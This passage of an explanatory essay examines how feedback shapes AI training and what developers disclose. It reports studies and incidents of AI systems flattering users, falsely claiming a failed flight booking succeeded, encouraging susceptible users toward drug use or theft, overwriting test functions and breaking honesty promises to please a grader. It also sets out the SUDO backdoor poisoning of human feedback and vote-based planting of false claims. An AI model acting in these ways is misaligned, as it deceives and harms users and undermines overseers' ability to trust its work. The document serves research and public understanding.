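Keeping that secret probably doesn't help much. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews by *New Scientist*, quotes a rater it calls Alice who tells her chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. She thinks only the most careless people get caught. Anyone who has used a chatbot much can guess those signs, but nobody can guess which five items in a hundred are checks.

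Another rater, "Bob", broke the rules before he was promoted to a job catching others who did. His employer used software that took random screenshots, which sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab or folders whose names gave the rater away. Random screenshots can work even when raters know about them, because raters don't know when the next one will be taken, but they would not catch someone using a chatbot on a phone.

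These accounts come from a few people, so they can't show how much rating work chatbots do or how much damage this causes. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told *New Scientist* that models can "collapse" when they train on AI-generated text, but that this is probably not happening in practice, since even 10% human data offsets the effect. Preference data raises a different problem, because if a rater lets a chatbot choose between two answers, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences instead of the human ones the developer paid for.

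Some of the trouble starts with the labelling firms. In 2025 Futurism relayed a report by *Inc.* magazine that large numbers of "spammers" had exploited weak security and vetting in Scale AI's work for Google to get paid for bogus work. Casilli writes in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* that leaked internal documents showed Scale AI hiring en masse, without proper vetting, for programmes it marketed as staffed by experts. He also cites an investigation by the Kenyan media organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that highly qualified recruits around the world sat idle for months while people on minimal wages did the work.

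Both are secondhand accounts, and Casilli's is a critic's commentary. If they are right, the most important secret was who did the rating. A labelling firm could publish how many of its raters had passed a qualifications check and what share of the work those raters did. Spammers would learn almost nothing from those figures, but customers could question them if they were low.

### What leaked instructions told the public

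*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) used leaked documents to show that OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to improve its models. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer reads a conversation, writes down what the user was trying to do, then criticises several possible answers and rates each from one to seven. The instructions favour restrained, professional language and fewer emojis, and discourage flattery and "AI-speak".

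This disclosure seems hard to exploit. A rival could train its model to use fewer emojis, but OpenAI considers that an improvement. A rater who wanted to slant the results already had the instructions. The list helps the public understand why ChatGPT writes as it does, and critics can now ask whether it still flatters people despite the rule against doing so.

Many users were probably more surprised that contractors could read their conversations at all. Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a filter to remove names, addresses and similar details from the conversations, though it acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifying information. Reviewers also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes a location. Conversations on the Free, Plus and Pro plans can be selected for this review unless the user changes a setting.

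Cox asked OpenAI whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. OpenAI didn't answer directly, but after publication it pointed to a page on its website that says humans may review content to "improve model performance". Anthropic told him it also has people review real conversations, but only from users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

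The leak also shows why a company might publish its instructions but withhold the examples. Cox saw real prompts as well as the rules, and those prompts contained other people's private information.

### Raters who want to change the model

Lazy raters mostly add noise, but others want a particular result. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage training, though they doubted it made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating.

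The number of false ratings a saboteur needs depends on their goal. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a hidden password in a model. In their scenario, a malicious rater writes harmful requests that end in the password, "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, anyone who adds the password to a request can get a harmful answer, but the model refuses as usual without it.

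They simulated this by altering part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic, then trained models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safe answer above the harmful one.

| Share of false comparisons | Without the secret word | With the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 75% | 43% |
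| 4% | 74% | 30% |
| 10% | 74% | 27% |

The reward model was therefore easy to corrupt, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it. Corrupting the chatbot itself was harder and took about 5% of the data, or 2,100 comparisons. During chatbot training, the reward model scores the chatbot's new answers, which the attacker can neither choose nor label. About 3% was enough if the developer made two passes over the data during this training, or if the attack targeted only requests about murder. The narrower attack had little effect on other subjects.

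If ten thousand raters each supply the same amount of data, supplying 5% of it takes 500 people working together. Rando and Tramèr think this may be impractical. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same requests in both stages of training, so an attack on a better-guarded system would probably be harder. But their models were small by current standards, and they did not test every way of choosing the false examples.

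Hidden check questions would do little against this attacker, who can answer every ordinary question honestly. A better defence is to have one person write the request and another compare the answers, an option Rando and Tramèr mention. If the company paired people at random and 5% of them were attackers, only 0.25% of comparisons would have an attacker in both roles. Honest raters would judge 95% of the requests containing the secret word, and their judgements would teach the reward model to ignore it. The company could announce this arrangement without weakening it, as long as raters couldn't choose their partners.

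Extra knowledge also gave the attacker little advantage. When Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to find the most harmful examples and falsified only those, this affected the poisoned reward model about as much as falsifying random examples did.

### A rule that makes lying pointless

Some raters may lie about their preferences to get a chatbot that suits them better. A method for combining different raters' preferences is strategyproof if no rater can expect a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that two existing methods are not strategyproof.

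Their proof for one of the methods uses two raters. Suppose, for illustration, that one cares only about brevity and the other only about sources. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the method chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Her value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

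The damage can be much worse with more raters, because this method estimates how strongly each person prefers an answer and adds up the estimates. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which infers the strength of a preference from how consistently the person chooses the same answer. Suppose 100 honest raters each choose A over B 51% of the time. The formula gives each of them a preference of 0.04 for A, or 4 in total. One rater who chooses B 99% of the time gets a preference of 4.6 for B and outweighs the other 100 combined. In the paper's worst case, a dishonest rater does this by pretending to care about a feature that his favourite answer happens to have, though neither he nor anyone else cares about it.

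This result holds only if the honest raters have very mild preferences and the liar can claim a very strong one. If the company just counted clicks, A would still be narrowly ahead. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices in a single reward model, so the worst case doesn't directly apply to it. But Kleine Buening and colleagues cite other work finding that ordinary RLHF can also reward misreporting.

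A strategyproof method is one in which no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method with *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting. When there are three or more possible outcomes, a voting rule that never rewards lying must in effect follow one fixed voter or ignore all but two of the outcomes. If the rule follows one rater out of 100, the other 99 may get nothing they want.

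Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better results. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate, from each rater's choices, how much weight that person gives to each feature of an answer.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, meaning the middle value when the raters are in order.
3. Allow for errors in the estimates by assuming the least favourable plausible medians, and choose the model that does best on that assumption.

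Suppose five raters give sources weights of −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The median is 2, so the model should cite more sources. The first rater, who wants fewer, could claim a weight of −100. That would lower the average from 1.8 to −18, but the median would stay at 2. She could change the median only by claiming a weight above 2, which would move it further from what she wants.

If the company knew every reported weight exactly, lying would gain a rater nothing. In practice it has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices, and an error could change whether a median is positive or negative. The possible gain from lying has a limit:

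gain ≤ c × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here *d* is the number of features, *k* is the number of raters, and *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The term κ is smaller when those comparisons cover the range of possible models well, *c* is a constant, and δ is the small probability that the limit does not hold. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater would halve the limit.

The loss in quality has two parts. The first comes from estimation errors, which matter more as the number of raters grows. If the company doubles the number of raters, each may need to make four times as many comparisons to keep the guarantee on this part equally tight. The second arises because the median ignores strength of feeling. If three raters like emojis a little (+1 each) and two hate them (−10 each), the median is +1 and the average is −3.4, so the model would use emojis although the group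 would be happier overall without them. Under Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee, this second part of the loss shrinks with more raters. That is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but 5,000 raters divided in the same way would produce the same result.

A company could publish this rule safely, because a rater who understood it would see little to gain from lying. But the guarantee only covers a rater who lies alone, and a large enough group could still move a median. It also assumes that a model can change each feature of an answer separately, whereas adding sources usually makes an answer longer. The rule does nothing about raters who don't care how the model turns out, so a company would still need hidden checks to catch people who guess.

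### What raters want to know

Raters also have their own reasons to want disclosure. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for, and managers referred only to "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and within days a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent she needed to get a flat.

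Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes another rater, "Victoria", whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she went over it. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects treat very fast work as a possible sign of AI use, so a rater under both rules could lose her job for working too fast while trying to stay within the time limit and get paid. Alice told *New Scientist* that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts instead of very low pay on projects that end without warning. Alice was breaking the rules, so she has an interest in making that argument, but a time limit that is too short does give honest raters a reason to cut corners.

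Appeals are harder to reconcile with secrecy. One contractor showed Cox what appeared to be a dismissal letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. That person admitted using AI, but a rater under false suspicion would have trouble answering such a vague charge. If reviewers wrongly accused 1% of ten thousand honest contractors, 100 people would lose their work. When someone fails a hidden check, a company could show them the question and then retire it. For suspected AI use, it could show the evidence to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's conclusion.

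Keeping the client's name from raters makes some sense, because a rater who wants to plant a secret word needs to know which company's model will contain it. But Katya, who had lost marketing work to ChatGPT, might reasonably have wanted to know whether she was now training its successor. Hiding the rate of pay, the rules for withholding it or the likely length of a project does nothing to stop cheating.

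## Thumbs-up buttons: user feedback as a training signal

ChatGPT's users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Unlike paid raters, these users have no instructions to follow and no hidden checks to pass. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from late April 2025, confirms that the company uses these votes to train its models.

A few people could plant something in a model by voting dishonestly. Researchers have planted false claims in small models using only prompts and votes. Most people could also vote honestly and still reward answers that are bad for them. OpenAI ran into trouble with honest votes in April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

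### Planting a claim by voting

A malicious paid rater may be able to plant a secret word by writing requests and mislabelling the answers. An ordinary user can also write requests, but can only vote on the answers the model gives. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is enough to change what a model tells other users.

Developers had some reasons to think dishonest votes weren't a serious risk. Honest votes should outweigh a few dishonest ones, and researchers had often described preference training as a way to change a model's tone and style, not its knowledge. Users also can't write the model's answers, so they can only approve of something it already says.

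The attacker gets round this last obstacle by asking in a way that makes the model give a true answer on some occasions and a false one on others, then approving only the false ones. Training on those votes makes the false answer more likely. It works best when the model starts out evenly divided, because of how the training method scores an approved answer:

r = ln(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before training)

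Training pushes r up for approved answers. If the model gave the false answer half the time before training, r can rise from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. If it already gave that answer 99% of the time, r can rise only to about 0.01, so approving it teaches the model almost nothing. If it gave the answer once in a thousand attempts, r could rise much further, but the attacker would have to ask about a thousand times for each chance to approve it.

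The model learned to make the false claim in reply to the attacker's odd requests, and some of this change carried over to ordinary questions on the subject, since the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. More of it carried over when the attacker's request also included the ordinary question.

Hillel and colleagues ran their main tests on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 imitated the attacker's votes and 1,800 came from a public dataset standing in for ordinary users. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data. After training, they asked the model to choose between a healthy answer and the attacker's. They also asked it open-ended questions and had GPT-4o judge its answers.

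| What the attacker tried to plant | Model chose it from two options | Model produced it in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that an invented animal exists | 51–65%, up from 5% | Hardly ever |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Hardly ever |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the attack.

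The last column matters more than the middle one because people mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions. The invented animal and the false news hardly appeared there, even when the researchers used 5,000 examples and the attacker supplied 40% of them. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, 16% of answers contained false content, but a company would be very likely to notice an attacker who supplied half of its feedback.

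Someone with access to the training data could do far more. When the researchers put ordinary questions with false answers directly into the data, at the same 10% share, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. So preventing users from writing the model's answers does offer protection. That protection failed for the insecure code, probably because the model could already write the code both ways and the votes only had to make the insecure version more likely.

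The attack was also much less effective against direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that learns from pairs of answers. After DPO training on the same data, the model chose the false claim about the animal 11% of the time and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. The 11% figure is far below the 51% for KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects "comparable to KTO". A company's choice of training method may matter more than how many of its users are dishonest.

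Their results on dilution are more worrying for a large company. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 false examples were enough to have a clear effect, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when those 100 were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples. The number of false examples mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the false examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If that also holds at a much larger scale, having more honest users offers little protection. But the lowest share of false examples in that test was about 1%, and 100 votes among ten million would be a share a thousand times smaller.

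Nobody has shown that the whole attack works on a commercial system. GPT-5 gave the attacker's preferred answer in 43% of trials, so the prompting step works on a leading model from 2025, but the researchers couldn't train GPT-5 on the resulting votes. Companies may filter votes before using them. In the published examples, the attacker's request for a factual claim contains the claim almost word for word, so a filter could look for answers that copy the request. But this filter would also discard votes from honest users who had pasted in a paragraph for the model to correct.

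### Honest votes for flattery

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that the chatbot was flattering them absurdly. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by being overly flattering or agreeable. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

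By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation that week and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

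In the fuller account, OpenAI explained that it trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

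An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone changing the primary signal. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes make up 10% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64. The flattering answer scores higher whenever votes make up more than about 29%. OpenAI didn't disclose its real weights or identify the primary signal in either account.

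The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which it had just added to the reward, so good results in that test were weak evidence that the model had improved. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, discouraged it.

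OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), however, cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy before its release. Both accounts say OpenAI went ahead because users in the trial liked the new version. According to four employees, those users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

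The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions.

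### What OpenAI said before and after

In its note on the April 25 release, OpenAI mentioned better use of memory, improved problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but not the new reward. The Decoder complained that there was no detailed list of changes, and Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI was not sharing updated benchmark results. When announcing the update, Altman admitted that the model "glazes too much", meaning it flatters people.

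The May 2 account was much better. The developer Simon Willison, who had found the first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report after a service failure. OpenAI promised in the second account to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones, and to explain known limitations in those announcements. It also promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

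OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, as they stood in August 2026, show that it has mostly kept the promise to announce changes. They cover changes as small as a March 2026 update that cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". They also cover OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of another model, o4-mini, in June 2025 after its monitoring tools detected a rise in content flags. One announcement seems to have come late. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long a model spent thinking, but the change appears only in a note from February 4, where OpenAI also admitted that it had cut a third setting by mistake.

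OpenAI has done less well at reporting limitations. It listed some in two notes from June 2025, but none in its notes on four updates to its Instant models between February and May 2026. It publishes longer safety documents for major launches, so some limitations may appear there instead.

Neither promise covers changes to the reward. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. This could mean that OpenAI had used votes to reward the model during training, or that staff had read complaints and changed the model's instructions. Users can't tell which, and only the first would risk repeating the trouble of April 2025.

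Press reports suggest that users' choices have a larger role in training than OpenAI's accounts of the incident describe. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a page of reading notes by ziyunli, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. OpenAI's internal name for the method was "local user preference optimization". In its May account, OpenAI mentioned side-by-side comparisons only as a way of testing models. If the report is right, OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward to a model it had already trained heavily on what users liked.

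OpenAI also has commercial reasons to continue. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* cites the *Journal*'s reporting on a memo in which Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as Arena. The report came out in December 2025, seven months after the company apologised for relying too much on short-term feedback.

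### Models that learn whom to manipulate

The April update flattered people so openly that they noticed within two days. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training on approval can also produce behaviour that most users would never see.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. No outsider tried to corrupt this feedback. The researchers trained the model on the votes with KTO, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

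Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful ways to win approval. In one setting, it tried to book a flight for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. In another, it acted as a therapist and learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or steal. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

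Not everyone who talks to a therapist chatbot would reward such encouragement, so the researchers tried a mixed population. Most users voted for good advice, and as few as 2% voted for harmful encouragement. The background information on this small group suggested they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

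This behaviour is easy to miss because tests usually measure averages. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see about two with susceptible users, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. The real proportion could be smaller. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people. A trial with 1,000 random users would include, on average, fewer than one of them. A model could therefore respond badly to half a million people and still do well in an A/B test, although these figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed the users OpenAI identified.

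Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, in some cases making up 75% of it. The therapist chatbot remained about as harmful as before, but it did better on publicly available safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about its failures and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

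The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. Checking the model's answers on the training conversations detected manipulation better, at least when it was obvious. But only the developer has those conversations, so no one else can run this check.

Asking the model to reason in private before answering didn't reliably expose the problem either. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it sometimes showed a willingness to deceive them.

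Simulated users may be much easier to manipulate than real ones, and the researchers designed these to reward bad behaviour in particular situations, though they had good reason not to run the therapist experiment on real people. The results show what training on votes can produce when some voters reward harmful answers, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots. They also suggest that users' votes are riskier than paid ratings in one respect, because a model usually has no information about a paid rater but can get a great deal about a user from the conversation, and more if it has a memory of earlier ones.

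### What earlier disclosure could have caught

Neither OpenAI nor the *New York Times* reported any organised attempt to influence the votes before the April update. Honest users had rewarded flattery, so keeping the use of votes secret would not have prevented the fault.

Announcing the new reward on release day wouldn't have prevented the flattery either, and people noticed it almost at once. But an announcement might have helped them understand it and decide how to vote. Someone who knew that votes shaped the model might have hesitated to give a thumbs-up to an answer that called them a genius.

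Earlier notice would have been more useful, especially if outside researchers could also have tried the model. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Williams and colleagues used public ones from 2023. The April model's flattery was so obvious that such a test would probably have caught it, though it might well have missed the therapist chatbot that misled only 2% of users.

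OpenAI could also have published figures on how people vote. Suppose users approved of 80% of answers that agreed with them and 60% of equally accurate answers that corrected them. Anyone who saw those figures could have predicted that training a model on the votes would reward agreement, before OpenAI did it. Publishing aggregate figures like these wouldn't reveal any conversations, and a manipulator could already guess that people like being told they are right.

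But OpenAI already had a warning from its own testers and released the model anyway. Telling the public more might not have changed that decision. An outside auditor might have, if the auditor could read the testers' comments and had the power to delay the release. Auditors could also examine the model's answers on conversations from its training data, the check that Williams and colleagues found most useful. They would need strict privacy rules, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want strangers to read.

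Most of this would be of little use to someone trying to plant a false claim. OpenAI has already said that it trains on votes, and anyone who sees a thumbs-up button can guess as much. Knowing how much weight votes carry would help an attacker more, because it indicates whether an attack is worth the trouble. Knowing the training method would also help, since the attack worked much better against KTO than against DPO. Knowing the filters would help even more, since an attacker who knew that the company discarded answers copied from the request could reword them.

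Sampling, which Community Notes already uses openly, would also help. If a company trained on a random 1% of votes, an attacker who needed 100 false examples in the training data would have to cast about 10,000 false votes. The company would also lose 99% of its honest votes. That loss would do little harm if Hillel and colleagues are right that the number of false examples matters more than their share, because the remaining honest votes would still far outnumber the false ones.

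## Models that learn how they are scored

If a developer publishes a web page explaining how it rewards its models, that page may end up in the training data for its next model. The page might then make it easier for that model to earn reward by exploiting flaws in how it is scored instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model might make a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

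Models already find such flaws by trial and error, guided only by their scores. To find out what a written description adds, researchers have trained models on invented documents about rewards and observed how the models behaved.

### Documents about cheating

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that they had trained several Anthropic models on two sets of fictional documents. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as never exploiting its rewards. The other described Claude as always exploiting them when it can, and Anthropic's training tasks as vulnerable. Neither set contained examples of cheating that a model could copy.

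The researchers then gave the models tasks that invited exaggeration, such as writing a glowing review of a phone, and had another model judge whether each answer counted as reward hacking. The table shows the results for the two most capable models.

| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude always cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
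| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The smaller models were less consistent. One didn't cheat more after the pro-cheating documents, and another didn't cheat less after the anti-cheating ones. The documents also had a small effect on more serious cheating. In coding tasks, Haiku tried to overwrite the function that tested its work in 0.09% of cases after the pro-cheating documents, compared with 0.02% without them.

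Realistic further training removed the test tampering and nearly all of the extra deception, although small increases in milder cheating sometimes remained. But the documents could leave an effect that didn't show at first. In a side experiment, models trained on different documents all seemed harmless after further training. When they were then rewarded for cheating, the models trained on pro-cheating documents reasoned about reward much more than the others.

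These results are preliminary, and producing them took a lot of text. The pro-cheating set contained about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), and most of the change came within the first 59 million. That would equal nearly 12,000 company reports on feedback processes, at 5,000 tokens each, all placed at the very end of the first stage of training. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post prompted by the study, warns that publishing descriptions of how AI might misbehave could make that behaviour more likely. The study's results point in the same direction, but they give little reason to expect any single publication to have much effect.

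Training a model on text about AI can also improve its behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added invented documents amounting to about 1% of a model's early training text. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions from 45% to 51%, while documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding good examples also worked far better than only filtering out bad ones, so a developer worried about what people write online about its models would do better to add good examples than to ask people to write less.

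Learning about Claude's supposed character is different from learning about a particular flaw in a test. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) came closer to studying the latter in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they trained four open models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described three ways to cheat on coding tests. The models learned about the cheats from these documents but mostly didn't become more inclined to use them. The researchers then trained the models on coding tasks with those flaws, without mentioning the flaws in the instructions. Both Olmo models learned to exploit them, but the two GPT-OSS models did so only when the instructions also described the flaws.

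A developer that publishes a known flaw in its scoring should therefore fix it before training the next model on text from the web. It should fix the flaw even if it doesn't publish it, because a model can find the flaw without reading about it.

### Documents about what a grader rewards

A model might also change its behaviour because it has learned what its grader rewards, even if the grader has no technical flaw. This is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model optimising for the grader's approval behaves the same as one following the developer's intent.

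Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by training copies of the same model on documents that made opposite claims. Some documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and others stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking its promise to a supervisor to be honest. The models were unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning and without any safety training.

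| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when documents said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so more reinforcement learning had made the model much more responsive to what it had learned about the grader. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about task completion added almost nothing. Those about honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour.

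This result favours publishing the intended behaviour, at least if the rewards match it. An accurate description could correct a model that has wrongly inferred that only results count. But the model's honesty would then depend on its belief about the grader, and could disappear when it thought no grader was present. The documents in the experiment were false, so a developer could get the same effect by misdescribing its own rewards, and outsiders who test only the model's behaviour might not notice.

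Training a model to cheat makes it even more sensitive to what its grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, using documents that described a grader's harmless preferences about coding style. The documents shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and shifted the behaviour of a version trained to cheat on tests by 86 points.

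### Telling a model that a flaw is allowed

These experiments suggest that developers should be careful about what models learn about their rewards. But researchers have also found that telling a model about a flaw in its rewards during training can make the consequences of exploiting it less serious.

The consequences can extend well beyond the flawed task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Telling the models in their instructions that the cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread, though they still cheated. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, either stopping the cheating itself or giving the model varied safety training also worked in the same study.

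The technique is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models that learned from written examples. In one case, every example was a program that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. The researchers added an instruction to each example asking for such a program, then left the instruction out during testing. The model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained without the instruction.

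The proposed explanation is that a model trained on cheating nobody asked for learns to cheat unasked, but if the instruction asks for the cheating, the model can fit the same examples by learning to follow instructions, which it mostly did already. Something similar may explain the wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny suggest that text from the web links cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding a model for cheating strengthens all of it. In their account, cheating that the instructions allow is no longer linked with the rest.

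In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones, which supports this explanation. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to protect better against it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model did not follow the instruction at all.

Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect in reinforcement learning with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The models that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost all the time. Those whose instructions described cheating as acceptable scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat, while those whose instructions didn't say this scored higher.

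They then tried to give the model the same message through documents, which is how a published disclosure would reach it. About 56,000 invented documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed persuaded, as it defended the idea in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received neither the documents nor the permission.

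A developer therefore can't assume that a model will follow a published explanation as it would an instruction, even if the model repeats the explanation correctly. Jose and Stastny think training on documents can create a new association but doesn't easily override an old one. Their evidence comes from another copy of the model, which they trained on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't have before. When that copy learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions changed as the documents implied. But they tested only one base model, and they acknowledge that a developer training a model on a statement of principles may use far more text and get better results.

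The instruction itself has several limits:

- The developer has to know about the behaviour in advance, since it can't ask for a flaw it hasn't noticed.
- Small changes in wording matter. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" the user's answer was correct made the instruction much less effective.
- Some models become more obedient to bad requests. Wichers and colleagues saw this in two of the six models they tested.
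- The result doesn't always replicate. Golechha and colleagues also tried the method, and in a later exchange of comments agreed that low rates of misconduct and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much.

Users may also be able to bring the behaviour back. *Countdown-Code* (2026) told two small models about a loophole during training, and they exploited it nearly every time. When the researchers removed the instruction, the cheating almost vanished. That is good for ordinary use, but it suggests that the models can still cheat if a prompt calls for it.

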